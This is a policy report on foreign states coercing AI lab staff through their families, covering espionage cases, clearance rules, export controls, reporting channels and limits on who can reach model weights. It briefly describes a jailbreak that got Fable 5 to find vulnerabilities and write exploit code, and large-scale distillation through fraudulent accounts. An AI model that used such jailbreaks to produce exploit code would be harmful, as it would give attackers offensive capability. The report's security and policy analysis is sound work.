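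Saudi officials also appeared supportive after the arrest. The consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail and not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. His wife and baby flew out of the country the day after the arrest, and prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked their tickets. His lawyers say that the man is a relative by marriage and that his wife left because of a visa problem and plans to return, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

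The FBI complaint, as summarised in *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026), alleges that for about a month before the device appeared, Alfozan used an internal AI agent to look up the calendars and equipment of meeting rooms. He had no authority to attend the meetings. With an assistant that can search a whole company, any insider, willing or coerced, could answer an officer's questions even if her own job would never have shown her the answers. OpenAI said that it used its own models to identify the person responsible, and that it had no sign that he had wrongly taken weights, source code or customer data.

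No public case shows a government using family pressure to make an AI lab employee hand over secrets. Two well-known prosecutions are too few to show how rare this is. Even if half of all insiders who took secrets from AI companies had been coerced, there would be a one-in-four chance that two randomly chosen cases involved no coercion. The cases are also not a random sample, because someone protecting a parent has more reason to stay silent than someone promoting a start-up. Coercion accounts for only a few per cent of Americans convicted of spying more generally, but the studies behind that figure exclude foreign nationals.

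### A worked example

There is no measurement of how often officials approach lab staff, so any estimate of the risk depends on guesswork. An example, with all inputs invented, shows how much. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 staff, 300 of whom have close relatives in a state that uses these methods. In any year, each of the 300 has a 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent chance that officials will approach them and demand information. Anyone they approach has a 5, 20 or 50 per cent chance of giving in.

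The expected number of people who give in each year is 300 times the chance that a person is approached that year, times the chance that a person who is approached gives in.

| Yearly chance of an approach | Expected approaches a year | Cases if 5% give in | Cases if 20% give in | Cases if 50% give in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 | 3 | 7.5 |

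The estimates range from one case in about 67 years to one every seven weeks, a 500-fold difference, though none of the inputs is obviously absurd. The chance that officials approach someone accounts for a factor of 50 and the chance that the person gives in for a factor of ten, so a lab that could learn only one of these should learn how often officials approach its people.

Existing evidence hardly narrows the range. In the 2018 survey, 9 per cent of China scholars reported an interview over a ten-year period. That is a little under 1 per cent a year if each had one interview, but few of those interviews were demands for anything secret. The best evidence on how likely people are to give in is only the London activist's impression that almost every Uyghur refuses.

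In every version of the example, nearly all of the 300 do nothing wrong. In the middle case 99.8 per cent of them get through the year without giving in, and in the worst case 97.5 per cent do. The risk builds up over time because the same people face it each year. If each year's chance is independent of the others, about three of the 300 would give in at least once over five years in the middle case, and about 36 in the worst.

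A lab can have a serious problem even when almost all its staff are trustworthy. In the middle case, it has a 45 per cent chance of having at least one coerced employee in a given year, and any one of the 300 has a 0.2 per cent chance of being coerced. The lab therefore has reason to protect itself, but suspecting someone because of her relatives would almost always be a mistake.

The arithmetic leaves out several things. Officials would presumably start with the people who have the best access, if they could identify them, rather than choose at random. A person who gives in may hand over something worthless. The calculation also assumes no risk from the other 700 employees, although Ding and Alfozan are accused of acting from motives that don't depend on having relatives to threaten.

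### Whether a state would need to coerce anyone

China has other ways to get what American labs know, most of them easier than coercion. The easiest is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers and requires no insider. Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that three Chinese developers had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Mahmood. By September, its threat report described 151 million training queries tied to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. China calls distillation a common practice in the industry.

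Hacking doesn't require an insider's consent either. Lohn argues that hackers will gradually be able to get some of what only insiders could once provide. In the past, a thief who stole a blueprint still lacked the experience of the engineers who made it work. Companies now write down much of that experience for their AI agents to use, and a hacker can copy whatever is written down.

China also benefits from volunteers and recruits. Ding approached the market himself. Yang Zhilin returned home legally, and China gained a leading AI company. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged it almost certain that China would keep using economic espionage and foreign talent recruitment, and advised Western AI companies to guard against distillation and the theft of intellectual property.

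There is also a gap between those who could apply the pressure and those who could use the results. The Ministry of State Security can send police to a researcher's parents, which Alibaba and Moonshot cannot do, but its officers would need an engineer to tell them what to ask and to judge the answers. Harris and Harris assume that the government passes stolen secrets to Chinese companies. Mahmood thinks that if China nationalised its AI industry, researchers could tell the spies directly what they wanted, which implies that the connection is looser now.

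Lohn adds that China has had less reason to steal than Americans tend to think. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable system regardless of cost, while Chinese companies are trying to spread cheap models that are good enough. He thinks China's reason to steal is growing, because the best models now give an advantage in cyberattacks and companies have begun to hold some of them back. He gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which China could not try for itself and so would have to steal to find out what the model could do.

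That change weakens the case against coercion. A rival can't distil a model it can't query. Distillation also copies a model's behaviour without revealing how the lab trained it or what the lab plans to do next. Hackers can take documents, but they may not know which experiments mattered, and a researcher who was there could quickly tell them. If labs improve their network security but don't protect their staff, coercing a researcher becomes easier relative to hacking.

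Money may also work less well on these people than on the spies in the American studies. Leading labs pay their researchers enough that a lecture fee, or even the kind of sum paid to a sailor, would mean little to them. A Chinese company can still offer a senior post or a great deal of money, but only someone prepared to leave would accept. For a researcher who is well paid, likes her job and intends to stay, her family may be an officer's only leverage.

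States without a comparable AI industry would have different reasons to target a lab. Iran or Russia would probably get little from a training method that needs more advanced chips than they have. A copy of a finished model or information about users could be useful to them, particularly information about exiles, whom their security services already pursue.

A state can also combine methods. Chinese local police already visit the relatives of people abroad for other purposes, so visiting an engineer's parents would take little extra effort. The greater risk to the state is that the engineer later reports the approach and it becomes public, which depends largely on whether she has someone safe to tell.

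## Screening staff by nationality or family ties

An officer gains little by threatening a researcher's parents if the researcher has no access to what he wants. A lab could therefore try to protect itself by keeping people with relatives in certain countries away from its most sensitive work. The US government does something similar when it grants security clearances, but officials judge each applicant separately. In June 2026 it took a much blunter approach, barring foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from two of the company's models for 18 days, wherever their families lived.

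### How a security clearance treats relatives abroad

Federal employees and contractors who need classified information have to satisfy 13 guidelines, set out in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Guideline B deals with foreign influence. It covers people whose loyalties are divided, and also people whom someone abroad could pressure or coerce, however loyal they are. The main conditions that can disqualify an applicant are:

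- contact with a relative, friend or colleague who lives in a foreign country or is its citizen, if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or coercion
- ties to a foreign person or government that could make the applicant want to help them by passing on protected information
- failure to report such ties when the rules require it
- substantial property or business interests abroad
- signs that a foreign country's representatives are trying to make the applicant more vulnerable to coercion

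The main conditions that can outweigh them are:

- the country, the relationship and the relatives' positions make it unlikely that the applicant will have to choose between them and the United States
- the applicant's sense of obligation to the foreign person is minimal, or the applicant's ties to the United States are deep and long-standing
- the contact is casual and infrequent
- the applicant has promptly reported contacts, requests or threats from foreigners as the rules require
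- the property abroad is too small or routine to serve as leverage

Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. An approach by foreign officers can raise a concern even if she did nothing to invite it. Reporting it promptly counts in her favour, which gives her a reason to come forward if she trusts officials to credit her for it.

The applicant in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-00750* (2025) was a 30-year-old who worked for a defence contractor. He grew up in Hong Kong, moved to the United States in 2012, became a citizen about four years later and served for eight years in the military reserve. His mother was a nurse and his father an entrepreneur, and neither had any connection with the government. The Defense Department still declined to give him a clearance in June 2024, because his parents lived in Hong Kong and his grandparents had given him a home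 there worth about $350,000.

Administrative judge Richard Cefola decided in the applicant's favour in February 2025. He agreed that the parents and the property raised concerns under Guideline B, but thought other facts outweighed those concerns. The parents held British National (Overseas) status, so he considered them free to leave for Britain, and the applicant planned to sell the property and invest the money in the United States. The government appealed, and in May the appeal board rejected each of these points.

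The board held that Hong Kong has to be assessed together with China, and that someone with relatives in a hostile country needs a "very strong showing" that they pose no risk. The parents' British status was not enough, because it is not citizenship, their British passports had expired in 2006, and nothing suggested that they would move even if someone threatened them. The applicant spoke to his parents several times a month, and the board presumes that contact with close family is never casual. The board also found that the judge had treated the property as a future inheritance when the applicant already owned it. The property was worth nearly twice his annual salary and American savings combined.

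The board reversed the decision, though it said the applicant's conduct and character were not in question. It reasoned that even people of unimpeachable character might "place the safety of loved ones ahead of other competing interests". Nothing in the decision suggests that anyone had ever approached him or his parents.

Nine months later, in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), the board used the same words about another defence contractor employee, an American-born man in his mid-twenties. His retired parents lived in Taiwan, whose government is friendly to the United States. He rang his mother weekly and his father monthly, and had gone back in 2023 for compulsory military service. Cefola had again granted the clearance, and the board reversed him.

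Applicants with similar families have sometimes succeeded. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 03-22027* (2005), Cefola granted a clearance to a man whose parents and sister lived in China and whom he had visited four times since 1998. He called them every month, had about $350,000 in equity in his American house, and said he didn't intend to visit again. Published disputes can't show how often people with relatives abroad get clearances, because applicants the department approves at the start don't need a hearing. But for someone with parents in China, the recent appeal decisions come close to a presumption of refusal.

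The board named Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as countries that US law identifies as hostile, and said others could qualify. Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Egypt are not on that list, although officials in all three have put pressure on people abroad. Labs could not simply adopt the test, because clearances normally go only to US citizens and a foreign-national researcher would fail regardless of where her parents lived.

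### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person anywhere access to either model, including foreign employees in the United States.

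The government's concern appears to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, rather than employees' families. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that this was the company's understanding. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic objected that less capable public models could do the same.

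The letter cited a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but that applying the rule to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported.

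Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone on the day the letter arrived. The order was also awkward for Anthropic because many of its own researchers are foreigners. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that applying the same rule to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreign nationals work on them. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) cites the New York Times as noting that staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain could also lose access.

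The government withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign-national staff and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version meant for the public.

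On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order showed that Washington could exclude foreign staff overnight without alleging that any of them had done anything wrong. It was not meant to prevent coercion and lasted less than three weeks, so it is no evidence of whether excluding foreign staff would stop a foreign government from coercing them.

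### Deemed exports

The order could reach employees in San Francisco because American law treats some conversations and file transfers inside the country as exports. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) explain. A company that shows controlled designs for an infrared camera to a Chinese engineer in New Mexico may need the same licence as it would to send them to China.

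Whether using an AI model counts as a release is disputed. Someone who types a prompt sees the answer but not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release would be a considerable stretch. The bureau had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers.

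Employees who handle model weights directly probably do receive the technology, so a rule limited to weights would be on firmer legal ground than the June order. It would also affect the labs' own staff far more than the public. The Biden administration had planned to put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

The deemed-export rules do not apply to US citizens, green card holders (permanent residents) or people with protected status such as refugees, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The rules depend on immigration status, not family ties. The June letter used nearly the same definition of a foreign person. The table compares how these rules would treat four invented researchers, none of whom has done anything wrong.

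| Researcher | Guideline B | Deemed-export rules and the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalised American with parents in Nanjing | Parents are a serious obstacle | Exempt |
| Chinese citizen with a green card and parents in Nanjing | Not normally eligible for a clearance | Exempt |
| Chinese-born Canadian on a US work visa, with parents in Nanjing | Not normally eligible | Covered, as a Canadian |
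| British citizen on a US work visa, with no relatives outside Britain | Not normally eligible | Covered, as a Briton |

Ordinary deemed-export rules may not require a licence for Britain or Canada, depending on the technology, but the June order required one for every country. Under either set of rules, the Chinese police could pressure the first three researchers through their parents, and the export rules exempt two of them.

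### What anti-discrimination law allows

Employers screening staff on their own initiative have less freedom than the government. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by national origin, which includes ancestry. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that this doesn't forbid discrimination by citizenship unless its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A rule against people with parents in China would mostly exclude people of Chinese descent, so it would be easy to challenge.

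A separate provision of immigration law forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. They may still have a claim under Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era civil rights statute that some federal courts have read as forbidding private employers to discriminate against non-citizens. The rules exempt jobs that legally require a security clearance, and restrictions required by a law, regulation or government contract. Most research jobs at AI labs do not fall under these exceptions, though the June order probably did while it lasted.

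Employers whose checks go further than export law requires can face legal claims. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-compliance checks had made permanent residents show unexpired foreign passports before they could start work. Export rules exempt permanent residents and did not require the passports.

A lab has more freedom to ask all staff the same questions, such as whether foreign officials have contacted them or their families, and to limit everyone's access to what their job requires. These measures would also cover staff whom a nationality rule would miss.

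### The case for exclusion

Those who most fear Chinese insiders have mostly not proposed excluding Chinese researchers, but their argument leads towards it. The America First Policy Institute made this argument to the House select committee on China on 16 April 2026. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) relied, as in his brief for the institute, on the number of Chinese researchers in American AI and on the claim that Article 7 leaves them little choice. He concluded that a company's secrets are only as safe as the least trustworthy researcher who knows them.

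The committee wants stricter rules for universities. In October 2026 it published a report, "How to Stop Chinese Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research", with hundreds of pages of files on investigations of about 30 scientists, many of them Chinese American. The files came from the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. UA.News' *US House Committee releases data from checks of scientists* says the committee rejected universities' argument that tighter security might threaten academic freedom. An investigation into a scientist's alleged ties to China shows that officials were concerned, but it does not show that the scientist passed anything on or that anyone threatened a relative.

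Mahmood recommended minimum security standards for labs, protection for whistleblowers, and exercises in which the National Security Agency would test labs' defences, including against compromised insiders. He did not recommend barring Chinese nationals, though his premises support stronger measures than he proposed. If Chinese researchers really had no choice, a security exercise would be a weak remedy, and a lab would do better to keep those researchers away from its secrets altogether.

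One advantage of exclusion over the alternatives is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a colleague is under pressure, which is very hard to do, or on her willingness to report it. It might even protect her family, but only if officers knew that she couldn't open the weights. They might also want other information that she could still give them, such as her company's plans or which of her colleagues are unhappy.

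### Whom exclusion misses and whom it hurts

A citizenship rule misses most of the people a foreign government has worked on longest, because engineers who stay in the United States tend to become citizens. FBI agents found more than 250,000 pages of documents in the home of Dongfan Chung, a Chinese-born engineer on the space shuttle programme. Investigators came across him while looking into Chi Mak, who worked for a naval contractor. Both had become American citizens decades earlier. As far as is known, both acted willingly, so their cases are evidence about who can steal secrets rather than about coercion. But the rule would also exempt a naturalised engineer whose mother is in danger.

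The rule would also exclude many people to stop very few. Even in the worked example's middle case, 99.8 per cent of staff with relatives within reach get through a year without giving in, and a nationality rule would exclude foreigners with no such relatives as well. Research would suffer every day at a lab that needs those people. A government that could no longer coerce staff through their relatives could turn to volunteers, hackers or citizens.

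Screening by family ties, as Guideline B does, would catch the naturalised engineer. It would also catch nearly everyone like her, as the Hong Kong case shows, because the appeal board looks at what an officer could do to the parents, which a blameless person can do little to change. She could give up visits and telephone calls, but that is a lot to ask for a job, and cutting her off from home is often part of what the origin state wants.

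### What suspicion has cost so far

The fullest evidence on the harms comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Many of its cases against academics were about something else, usually an allegation that they had hidden Chinese funding or posts from an American university or grant agency. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, written for MIT Technology Review, Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants.

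The conviction rate makes the programme look weaker than it was, because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, and other cases were still open. The department also counted its successful case against Xu Yanjun, the officer who courted the GE Aviation engineer. The cases against scientists were much less successful. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. An appeal court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas in 2024.

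The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice. But he said that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent meant to avoid applying again. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. An organisation that campaigns for Asian American scholars distributed the questionnaire, and worried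 people had more reason to answer, so the survey probably overstates fear among Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The respondents were also university professors, who depend on federal grants in a way that AI lab employees do not.

Later studies measured how many scientists actually left. Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (2024) reported in *Reverse Brain Drain?* that departures of Chinese-origin scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and generous Chinese recruitment offers came in the same years, so the initiative can't account for the whole rise.

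Students may have reacted more than established scientists. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2024) compared career records and found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States. Those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries rather than to China. The study measured the effect of worsening relations between the United States and China in general, over a period that began before the China Initiative.

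None of this shows what a nationality rule would do to AI labs. Their Chinese researchers have been more inclined to stay than these studies might suggest, since most of those Sheehan and Zhuang followed had stayed. But those researchers could keep their jobs if they stayed, and under a nationality rule many would lose them. Even a few departures can matter a great deal in this field, as Yang Zhilin's did.

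Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California* (November 2026) that companies had been far too lax and needed policies to protect their property, but that these policies should be neutral on race and nationality. He feared a "witch hunt" that would drive innocent scientists to China, where they might develop technology to replace America's, and thought this was already happening to some extent. He also said that some Chinese employees in California complained they had missed promotions because of suspicion. Shih gave no figures, though his fear is consistent with the rise in departures after 2018.

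### When the visa depends on the employer

Many foreign-national researchers can be in the United States only because an employer has petitioned for them. On an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, a researcher may work only for an employer that has filed a petition for her. The employer must state on the petition whether it will need an export licence to show her controlled technology, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains. If she loses the job, she generally has up to 60 days to leave, change to another status or find another employer who will file a petition. Her husband and children usually depend on her visa to stay in the country.

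Suppose an officer visits this researcher's father and asks for information about her lab. If she tells the company's security team, it may welcome the report, but it may also suspend her access while it investigates, leaving her with little work to do. If the company then lets her go, she could soon have to return to the country whose officers she reported. An American citizen who reported the same approach would risk her job but not her right to live in the United States. The officer can point this out to the researcher, so her visa gives him an extra threat that is easy to make.

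No study has measured how often the fear of losing a job and visa keeps researchers from reporting an approach. It probably matters less to a famous researcher, who could have a new employer within days, than to someone two years out of a doctorate, though even a sought-after researcher would have to explain to the next lab why she left the last one. Hiding the approach is also risky, because if the company later learns of it from someone else, the researcher's silence will look like guilt. But that risk is distant and uncertain, while the visa deadline is set by regulation, and someone who is frightened for her father may well decide to wait.

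Nationality screening makes this worse. Someone who has seen her employer or the government exclude people like her has good reason to expect that reporting coercion will confirm their suspicions. A green card would remove the deadline and exempt her from the deemed-export rules. Employers can sponsor one, but annual limits for each country of birth often make people born in China or India wait years, and many of them need an employer throughout to keep their temporary status.

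## Reporting, support and limits on access

If a researcher hides a foreign officer's approach, he has more time to try again. Several measures could help her or limit the harm, whatever passport she holds and wherever her parents live. Police in the host state may be able to stop anyone there who is helping the officer. Her employer can make it safer for her to refuse him. Limits on access reduce what she could give him, and prosecutions and sanctions aim to punish his government for trying. These measures leave her parents within his reach, and only helping them leave the country would change that.

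### What happens when someone reports

The FBI takes reports by telephone and online, and its field offices often follow up for more detail. It asks people to keep screenshots, emails and text messages. Its officials say that the constitutional rights they protect extend to anyone on American soil, so people on work visas are covered. But agents need a federal crime to investigate, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2023 that no American law specifically makes transnational repression a crime. FBI officials told the GAO that gaps in the law limited what the bureau could do.

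Suppose police in Nanjing have visited an engineer's father. The FBI can record the approach, advise the engineer, and look for anyone in the United States working with the officers. It can't question the officers or send someone to her father's home. It has a better chance of success if an officer has to leave China to get what he wants, as Xu Yanjun did when he flew to Belgium.

British police face the same limit. Commander Dominic Murphy, then head of the Metropolitan Police's counter-terrorism command, gave evidence in May 2025 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Transnational repression in the UK* (2025) inquiry. He said police focus on crimes committed in Britain, which restricts their influence abroad, and that conduct too minor to be a crime can still be transnational repression. He called this "a bit of a blind spot".

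Britain has no dedicated telephone line for reporting this kind of coercion. Victims ring the ordinary police numbers, which Murphy defended because everyone knows them. The call handler then has to recognise that a complaint about harassment may involve a foreign state. Officers had viewed online training on state threats about 80,000 times, which Murphy said was not enough. The training was compulsory only in some areas, such as counter-terrorism. People who report a threat get security advice. Jarvis (2026), answering for the Home Office in April, said this support varies with the threat and can include help with cybersecurity.

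The government's public guidance, *What to do if you think you are the victim*, updated in May 2026, covers passwords, being followed in the street and keeping a log of incidents. It says people need not gather evidence before they call. It has no advice on what to do when police visit a relative abroad. The Tackling Transnational Repression in the UK Working Group (2025), a coalition that includes targeted communities, told the home secretary it was dismayed that the government's response to the inquiry had no appropriate definition of the problem and no clear plan for working with those affected.

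Canada's intelligence service has a national security line, but it exists to collect information on threats. *Engaging the Community* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2025) notes that callers cannot tell what response to expect and that many people in diaspora communities have never heard of the line. A June 2024 Canadian law made it a crime to intimidate someone on behalf of a foreign entity. It also lets the intelligence service share more information with outsiders, which could allow the service to warn a company about approaches to its staff.

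Australia offers a hotline and fact sheets in 41 languages. According to *More Action Needed to Ensure Safety* (Vaughan and Gorokhovskaia, 2025), community leaders say few people use the hotline to report transnational repression. The government does not publish the number of reports or the results of investigations. Some people who had reported incidents did not know what to do about pressure on relatives overseas, which may fall outside Australian jurisdiction. Adam, the Uyghur student, got little more help when he called the Australian police.

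### Why people stay silent

Reporting can help other people without helping the person who reports. Police who learn of ten similar calls may identify the officer behind them or find his local helpers, but the first person to report gets little benefit and faces an immediate risk. GAO staff found that victims were reluctant to come forward because they feared retribution. In their study of American campuses, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan heard that international students feared attention from police or immigration officials, thought that no university could help their parents, or expected a report to bring their families more trouble.

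Host states have caused some of the distrust themselves. FBI agents visited campuses during the China Initiative to explain how academics should declare foreign ties, and international students became more wary of reporting threats to the bureau. Canadian prosecutors have charged two federal police officers with using government systems to give China and Rwanda information on activists. According to an Iranian American legal group cited by Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, US immigration officers let Iranian consular staff visit detained asylum seekers to persuade them to go home. That account gives Iranian researchers a reason not to identify themselves to American officials.

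Murphy told the British committee that police had the powers they needed but "lack the ability to give people the confidence to report to us". Thomas Juneau, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, told the Canadian House of Commons Subcommittee on International Human Rights (*Evidence*, 2026) that he and a colleague had done about 100 interviews, mostly with victims of Chinese, Indian or Iranian pressure. Many complained that the authorities neglected them and knew little about the threat, although they also thought the government was taking it more seriously. Whether activists kept going depended above all on whether they had family in the country targeting them. These results are preliminary and concern activists, who usually have a cause and colleagues to support them.

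The Human Rights Foundation's *Toolkit to Counter the Chinese Communist Party's Transnational Repression* (2026), which grew out of a workshop for young activists, suggests that people who report an incident take a friend to the police station, describe what happened as both a human rights abuse and foreign interference, and ask how the police will protect their privacy and who their contact will be. An engineer could do all this, but it would be better to bring someone who knows the law, and her employer could pay for that person's help.

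### What an employer can offer

An officer who asks a researcher for information depends on her telling nobody, so the most useful thing an employer can do is give her someone to tell before she answers his first question. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recommend that universities set up a reporting channel that does not automatically alert the police, explains in advance what will happen to a report, and protects the rights of anyone accused. That protection matters in a lab because a frightened employee may name a colleague on little more than suspicion.

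A confidential channel is of little use if a researcher who uses it loses her job. A lab may have good reason to suspend her access to sensitive systems while it investigates, but it can still promise to keep her on full pay, give her other work and continue sponsoring her visa. It would have to make that promise to all staff before anyone needed it. The lab can't promise complete secrecy, because it may have to tell the government if she has already handed over a controlled file. She should hear this at the start and have her own lawyer, because the lab's lawyers represent the lab.

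A promise like this could attract false claims from someone who expects to lose her job. This risk is probably small, since a false claim would lead to an investigation of her. Starting green card applications early for everyone who needs one would also remove the officer's threat about a researcher's visa, without revealing which employees had reported anything.

Few employers have taken these steps. The University of Wisconsin–Madison publishes a guide that sends targeted students to its international safety office, and Yale covers the subject when new academics arrive. By contrast, Goucher College in Maryland suspended Leopold Munyakazi, a French teacher who had fled Rwanda, in 2009 after a Rwandan prosecutor visited and accused him of taking part in the 1994 genocide. The United States deported him in 2016, and he was later imprisoned for "genocide denial". No leading AI lab appears to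 have published a policy on what it would do for an employee whose relatives abroad were under pressure. Some may have an internal policy, but staff who haven't heard of it will expect to be treated badly.

Targets often want their institution to support them in public. After reports of Chinese officers' treatment of Zhihao Kong's family, Purdue's president condemned the intimidation and said that the university would punish any student who threatened another. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan advise administrators to consult the target or the family before making such a statement. Publicity is riskier for a researcher whom an officer has asked for secrets, because the officer would learn from it that she had reported him. She might prefer that he keep thinking she is of no use to him.

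Advice before travel can help with a different step, the meeting on a visit home. A lab can tell staff what exit bans are, what to say if police invite them to tea, and that reporting such a conversation will not count against them. The British guidance suggests that travellers tell someone when they expect to finish a journey and what to do if they don't return. This is useful for a researcher visiting China, who could be placed under an exit ban. Colleagues who know her return date will notice if she doesn't come back, and can contact her lawyer and consulate if she has left them the details.

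The Human Rights Foundation recommends a separate cheap phone for travel to high-risk countries. A lab can lend researchers an empty laptop and phone and block access to its systems from abroad, so that an officer who takes the devices or demands the password gets no lab data. The officer can still question the researcher, and may take the empty devices as a sign that she has something to hide. Lending them for all travel, including trips to low-risk countries, would make them less conspicuous.

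Some advice for activists would cause trouble at a lab. The foundation suggests that people who need Chinese apps to talk to their families use a separate device, prefer video calls to text, delete chats regularly and speak in code. These precautions are sensible for a dissident, but an investigator who found an engineer taking all four would probably think she was a spy. A security team that understands why people protect their families this way is less likely to make that mistake, and could agree on the arrangements with her beforehand.

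An employer can also help relatives to move. American employers can usually bring a researcher's spouse and children on her visa, but only adult citizens can sponsor their parents for permanent residence, so her parents may be able to come only as visitors for years. A lab could pay for lawyers, flights and housing, which would cost little beside a leading researcher's salary. The family has to leave before officials take an interest in it. Many parents will not want to leave their home, their friends and perhaps other children, and even if they do leave, an officer can put pressure on a brother instead. Employers should offer help and let the family decide.

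### Limiting what one person can hand over

Access limits don't stop an officer from visiting anyone's parents. They reduce what he gains if his target gives in.

A lab can keep few copies of the weights, store them on systems that few people can reach, and divide access among staff. One group may be able to run a model but not copy it, while another maintains the storage but cannot read what is on it. On the rare occasions when the weights have to be moved, the system can require two people to approve. It can also record who opened, copied or approved what, in a log that those people cannot alter.

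The worked example shows roughly how much limiting access could help. In its middle case, each employee with relatives within an officer's reach has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of giving in. If 30 such employees can copy the weights, the chance that at least one gives in during a year is 5.8 per cent. Cutting the 30 to three lowers that chance to 0.6 per cent. Also requiring two of the three to act together lowers it to about one in 83,000, if the risks to them are independent.

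The last figure is too optimistic, because an officer who has won over one person can ask her who the other two are. If he approaches both, and each has a 20 per cent chance of giving in, he finds a second helper 36 per cent of the time. The yearly risk is then about 0.2 per cent, or once in roughly 460 years, still far below 5.8 per cent. These numbers are invented and leave out employees who act for money. They also assume that the second person checks each request, but someone who approves 50 a day from a colleague he likes may approve some without reading them.

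Logs help most after an incident, and only if someone reads them. Linwei Ding kept copying files from Google for a year. Good logs also protect innocent people, because an investigator can start with who opened a file instead of who has family in China. Access limits also have to cover AI assistants, including agents like the one Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used at OpenAI. Such an agent should have access only to what its user is allowed to see.

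Banks and nuclear weapons programmes have long used these ideas, and security specialists have pressed AI labs to adopt them for some time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to steal a model, including extortion of staff. It recommends that labs gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and set up programmes against insider threats. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders.

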